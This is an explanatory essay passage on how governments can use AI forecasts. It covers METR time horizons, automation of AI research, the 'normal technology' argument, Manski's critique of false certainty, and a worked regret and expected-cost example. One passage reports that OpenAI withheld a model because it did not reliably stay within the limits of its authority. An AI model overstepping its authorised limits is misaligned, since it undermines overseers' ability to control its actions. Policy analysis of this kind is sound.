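Official assessments also go out of date quickly. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of scientists writes for governments, first appeared in January 2025. Updates came out in October and November because capabilities had advanced too fast for an annual report to stay current, and a second edition followed in February 2026.

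METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks it completes with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. The time horizon is much shorter when the required reliability is higher. In December 2025 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at 50% reliability. At 80% reliability, the longest time horizon of any model was only 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey in April 2026. It rose to 3.1 hours in May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, and was already close to the 3.4 hours that experts had forecast for the end of the year.

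### From a test result to a recommendation

A policy document usually gets from a benchmark to a recommendation in several steps. The argument is that a machine does well on a test, so it will soon match people at real work, which will change the economy or the balance of power, so the government should act. Each step needs its own evidence, which is usually weaker than the evidence for the step before.

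Sarma and colleagues wrote for US officials, and they treat AGI both as a prize that rival nations might win first and as a source of danger. (Language models drafted most of their text, and people directed and checked it. The reviewers found wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist.) Their chain of reasoning looks like this:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
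| Claude Opus 4.5 completes tasks of nearly five hours half the time | Direct measurement, on software tasks only |
| Systems of this kind will reach human-level ability across most work | Extrapolation from past trends, surveys and prediction markets |
| Such systems could speed up AI research, or help attackers more than defenders | Theoretical models and disputed early evidence |
| Governments should test models before release and plan for early AGI | An argument about the costs of preparing too early or too late |

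Extrapolated dates for human-level AI are very sensitive to the assumed rate of progress. Suppose "human-level" means completing a three-month project, or about 500 hours of work. That is 100 times the five-hour horizon of December 2025, or about 6.6 doublings. METR's horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and at that pace they would reach 500 hours in late 2029. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI will complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. From the same five hours, that would require a doubling about every four and a half months. The faster pace is plausible because the five-hour result was above the long-run trend. But both calculations assume that a trend in software tasks will continue for tasks 100 times longer, and neither covers work such as nursing or diplomacy.

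The recommendation in the last row depends less on the rows above it than the order suggests. Sarma and colleagues don't claim to know when AGI will arrive. They compare its arrival to a war over Taiwan, which US planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. They also argue that a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not it matches people at anything else. The case for testing models before release would therefore hold even if the extrapolation were wrong.

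Other recommendations do depend on parity. Sarma and colleagues propose triggers, or observable events that should make officials reconsider their assumptions. One is that AI systems "substantially" automate more than 50% of AI research. Within months, it was unclear whether this had happened. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the company's research and development work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that AI completed 26% of that work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026. AI has passed the 50% threshold by the first measure but not by the second. Both figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how they look.

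### Economic and budget scenarios

Finance ministries mostly want to know how AI will affect wages, taxes and growth. Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister in the Australian government, used the comparison with people in this kind of analysis in a March 2026 lecture, published as the Australian Treasury's *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026). He cites early evidence that AI raises the productivity of weaker performers most, by supplying knowledge they lacked. He reasons that routine thinking is becoming abundant, that a university degree may say less about how productive someone is, and that the scarce abilities may become those that are hard for machines to copy, such as judgement under uncertainty, framing problems, spotting errors and being willing to bear responsibility. Pay might then depend less on years of education than on whether someone has a job that requires judgement.

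Direct evidence supports only the first step, and Leigh marks the last as a research question. He also warns that the first step does not settle the issue even for inequality. He cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who found that pay gaps can widen even if AI helps low-skilled workers most, because income may shift from labour to capital and displaced workers may compete for the remaining jobs. The middle step assumes that machines will keep struggling with judgement, which Catalini and colleagues reject. Willingness to bear responsibility, in Leigh's sense, is not really an ability that machines might acquire, so it should be treated separately from spotting errors.

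A budget office has to turn such scenarios into revenue forecasts. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. National income is 100, of which workers receive 60, so the government collects 18 from wages and 6 from profits. If machines raise income to 130 but workers' share falls from 60% to 30%, the government collects 11.7 from wages and 13.65 from profits, a total of 25.35. The economy has grown by 30% but revenue by less than 6%. If workers' share had stayed at 60%, revenue would have risen by 30%, to 31.2. The office can't work out which case to plan for from a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2042, because labour's eventual share ranges from nothing to all of national income in the growth models described earlier.

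Researchers can also ask people to forecast economic quantities directly. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* describes a March 2026 study that did this, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The researchers, who included staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, paid about 560 participants, among them economists who specialise in AI, employees of leading AI companies and superforecasters. Forecasts of wages or growth avoid the dispute over what AGI means, since officials will eventually measure both, but they still rely on opinions about an economy that nobody has seen.

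### The case that adoption and control set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea that matching human ability is the event to plan for. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society about as gradually as electricity or the internet did. Their argument has four main steps:

1. A new ability affects the economy only after someone builds products with it and organisations change how they work to use them.
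2. These later stages have their own speeds, which depend on training, regulation, liability and habit, and a better model does little to hurry them.
3. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine or power grids, people adopt new systems especially slowly, and for good reason.
4. People decide how much access and authority to give a machine, so they can keep control through audits, monitoring and limited permissions even if it is more capable than they are.

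If this is right, a model could pass every test in the surveys and little would change that year. Governments would then gain more from making society resilient to accidents and misuse than from preparing for a particular date.

Considerable historical evidence supports the second step. Sarma and colleagues report that sector-wide productivity gains in US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. They also describe a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. In Denmark, researchers who tracked workers' pay and hours found minimal effects up to early 2024. Both studies concern much weaker systems than those of late 2026, so they are better evidence of how adoption starts than of how far it will go. Narayanan and Kapoor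 also predicted that machines would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of what happens is unpredictable for anyone. The best bots and the best human forecasters have had close results so far, which fits that prediction but would also be expected if machines were about to overtake people.

People who expect rapid change give two main replies. The first is that AI may not need decades to spread. A factory had to rebuild its floor to use electric motors, but anyone with an internet connection can use a new model the day it is released, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Leigh, who takes a middle position, thinks few people expect office work to take as long to reorganise as factories did. More speculatively, a sufficiently capable system might work out for itself how to fit into a company, which no earlier technology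 could do. This reply is more convincing about access than about results, because a hospital can buy access in an afternoon but still has to change its records, staffing and insurance before a model treats anyone.

The second reply is that the most important early adopters are the AI companies, where few of the usual obstacles apply. Their engineers understand the tools, no regulator has to approve each use, and the product is software. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged as of November 2026. The paper also reports that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. If AI speeds up AI research, years of progress could happen inside a few companies before the rest of the economy adopts the technology.

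This is the most serious objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, but the figures measure how much AI the companies use, not how much faster they make progress. Choosing experiments may be one of Jones's weak links. If people still do it and it takes half of a project's time, agents that wrote code instantly would only double the speed. Sarma and colleagues add that if new ideas are getting harder to find, more automation might be needed just to keep progress at its present pace. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* acknowledges that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people complete, though these can take them hours or days.

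The two sides are partly talking about different events. Rapid progress inside companies could happen alongside slow change everywhere else. Sarma and colleagues note that some analysts worry most about this combination, because outsiders would see little until the companies chose to release something. In that case, the fourth step, about control, matters most. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra can support either side. The company kept control over the release, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it had to withhold the model because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority.

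### Incredible certitude

Charles Manski criticised false precision in policy analysis long before he wrote about AI. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for a strong belief that lacks a credible foundation. One of his main examples is the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how proposed laws would affect the federal budget over ten years. In 2010 it forecast that the health-care reform then before Congress would cut deficits by about $140 billion. The law would change how millions of patients, employers, insurers and doctors behaved, yet Congress received a single number rather than a range. Manski also calls such estimates "conventional certitude", because everyone involved accepts the number as official whether or not it is accurate.

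Dominitz and Manski also describe "dueling certitudes", where people hold competing beliefs with equal and equally unfounded confidence. Forecasts of AGI include many examples. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk predicted a system more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025, and was "100%" sure that a system would eventually exceed the intelligence of all humans. Neither forecast included a range or a test that would settle whether it was right. By late 2026 people could still argue about whether Musk's first prediction had come true, because there was no agreed way to compare a chatbot with the most intelligent person.

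Surveys are less open to this charge. Their respondents give probabilities, and the middle half of the LEAP experts' distribution runs from 2039 to 2065. Briefings often add the certitude later by reducing the distribution to "experts expect AGI in 2050". Manski would still object to the probabilities, because he considers a subjective distribution no more credible than the reasons behind it. Forecasters have a measured record on questions that resolve within months, but Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a record on AGI. They rate predictions of specific dates among the least reliable signals, and consider growth in computing power and investment, and the general shift towards earlier dates, much more reliable.

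Their own analysis shows how hard the problem is to avoid. They largely assume that investment and progress will continue at some rate. They mention that another "AI winter", a period when research and funding decline sharply, remains plausible, but don't develop that scenario. In Manski's terms, this narrows the state space, though they do it openly and give their reasons.

The opposite error, nihilism in Dominitz and Manski's sense, is to conclude that nobody knows anything, so no forecast should affect policy. Estimates of AGI's arrival date from surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved earlier over the past several years. This shift doesn't establish which year a government should plan for, but it makes a plan that ignores early arrival harder to defend.

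### How much the date matters to a government

A hypothetical example shows when arguments about when machines will match people at most work should change a decision. A government must decide now how much to spend preparing for such machines. It could do nothing, run a full programme of testing, regulation and support for displaced workers, or prepare in stages, starting with a small team of experts and a set of warning signs. Progress is "fast" if the machines arrive before 2040 and "slow" otherwise. The table gives the total cost of each choice, including any harm from being unprepared.

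| | Cost if slow | Cost if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Full programme | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Staged preparation | 8 | 45 | 15 |

The lowest possible cost is 0 if progress is slow and 30 if it is fast. Doing nothing costs 100 in the fast case, so its regret there is 100 − 30 = 70. Staged preparation has a regret of 8 in the slow case and 15 in the fast case, so a government that follows minimax regret prepares in stages. A government that follows maximin runs the full programme, whose worst cost is 30, compared with 45 for staged preparation and 100 for doing nothing.

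A government that minimises expected cost needs a probability p that progress is fast. Doing nothing costs 100p on average, the full programme costs 30, and staged preparation costs 8 + 37p. Staged preparation beats doing nothing when p is above 8/63, or about 13%, and beats the full programme when p is below 22/37, or about 59%.

The LEAP experts' answers imply a chance of about 20% by 2039, which favours staged preparation. A chance of 55% would favour the same choice, so officials who spent months moving the estimate from 20% to 55% would not change what the government does. But the estimate matters near the edges of the range that favours staged preparation. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which puts the chance by 2037 at around 30%. When the question was about whole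 occupations, the chance by 2037 was only 10%. The same survey therefore supports either staged preparation or doing nothing, depending on the question.

Someone who is certain of the date doesn't need the calculation. If progress is sure to be slow, doing nothing is the best choice, and if it is sure to be fast, the full programme is. An analyst with incredible certitude therefore rules out the staged option without comparing it with the alternatives, even though that option is best for nearly half of the possible probabilities of fast progress.

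At a 40% chance of fast progress, staged preparation costs 22.8 on average. If the government knew for certain whether progress would be fast or slow, it would pay 30 in the fast case and 0 in the slow one, or 12 on average. A perfect forecast would therefore save 10.8, which is the most the government should pay for better forecasting. A forecast that left the probability of fast progress between 13% and 59% would save nothing.

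These results depend on invented costs, and each of the changes below moves them.

| Change to the costs | Staged preparation has the lowest expected cost when the chance of fast progress is | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% to 59% | Staged preparation |
| Doing nothing costs 1,000 if fast | 0.8% to 59% | Staged preparation |
| Staged preparation costs 70 if fast | 21% to 35% | Full programme |
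| Full programme costs 15 | 13% to 19% | Full programme |
| Doing nothing costs 1,000 and staged preparation 378 if fast | 1.3% to 5.9% | Full programme |

Making the disaster ten times worse does not by itself justify the full programme. It rules out doing nothing at almost any probability, but staged preparation remains the best choice up to a probability of 59% because it is assumed to prevent almost all of the harm. If it prevents only the same share of the larger disaster as it did of the original, as in the last row, the full programme is best at any probability above about 6%. The choice depends on how much protection a small early start would give, which depends on whether the warning signs appear in time. In the third row they come late, perhaps because companies disclosed little about their progress, and staged preparation is best over a range of only 14 percentage points.

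Sarma and colleagues describe disputes among policy analysts that are partly about these entries. Those who want to prepare for early AGI point to dangerous capabilities released without safeguards and to rivals with better plans, which increase the harm from doing nothing. Their opponents point to rules that favour large companies over start-ups and deter research, which increase the harm from the full programme. Those harms are real but hard to count, so they are easy to leave out of the table.

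Defining the fast case as the one in which AI matches people may also be a mistake. Sarma and colleagues stress that systems well short of AGI could already be dangerous in hacking, biology or persuasion. In the example, the government would then bear part of the cost of 100 in the slow case too. If doing nothing costs 20 when progress is slow and staged preparation still costs 8, doing nothing is worse in both cases, and the government can rule it out without forecasting AGI.
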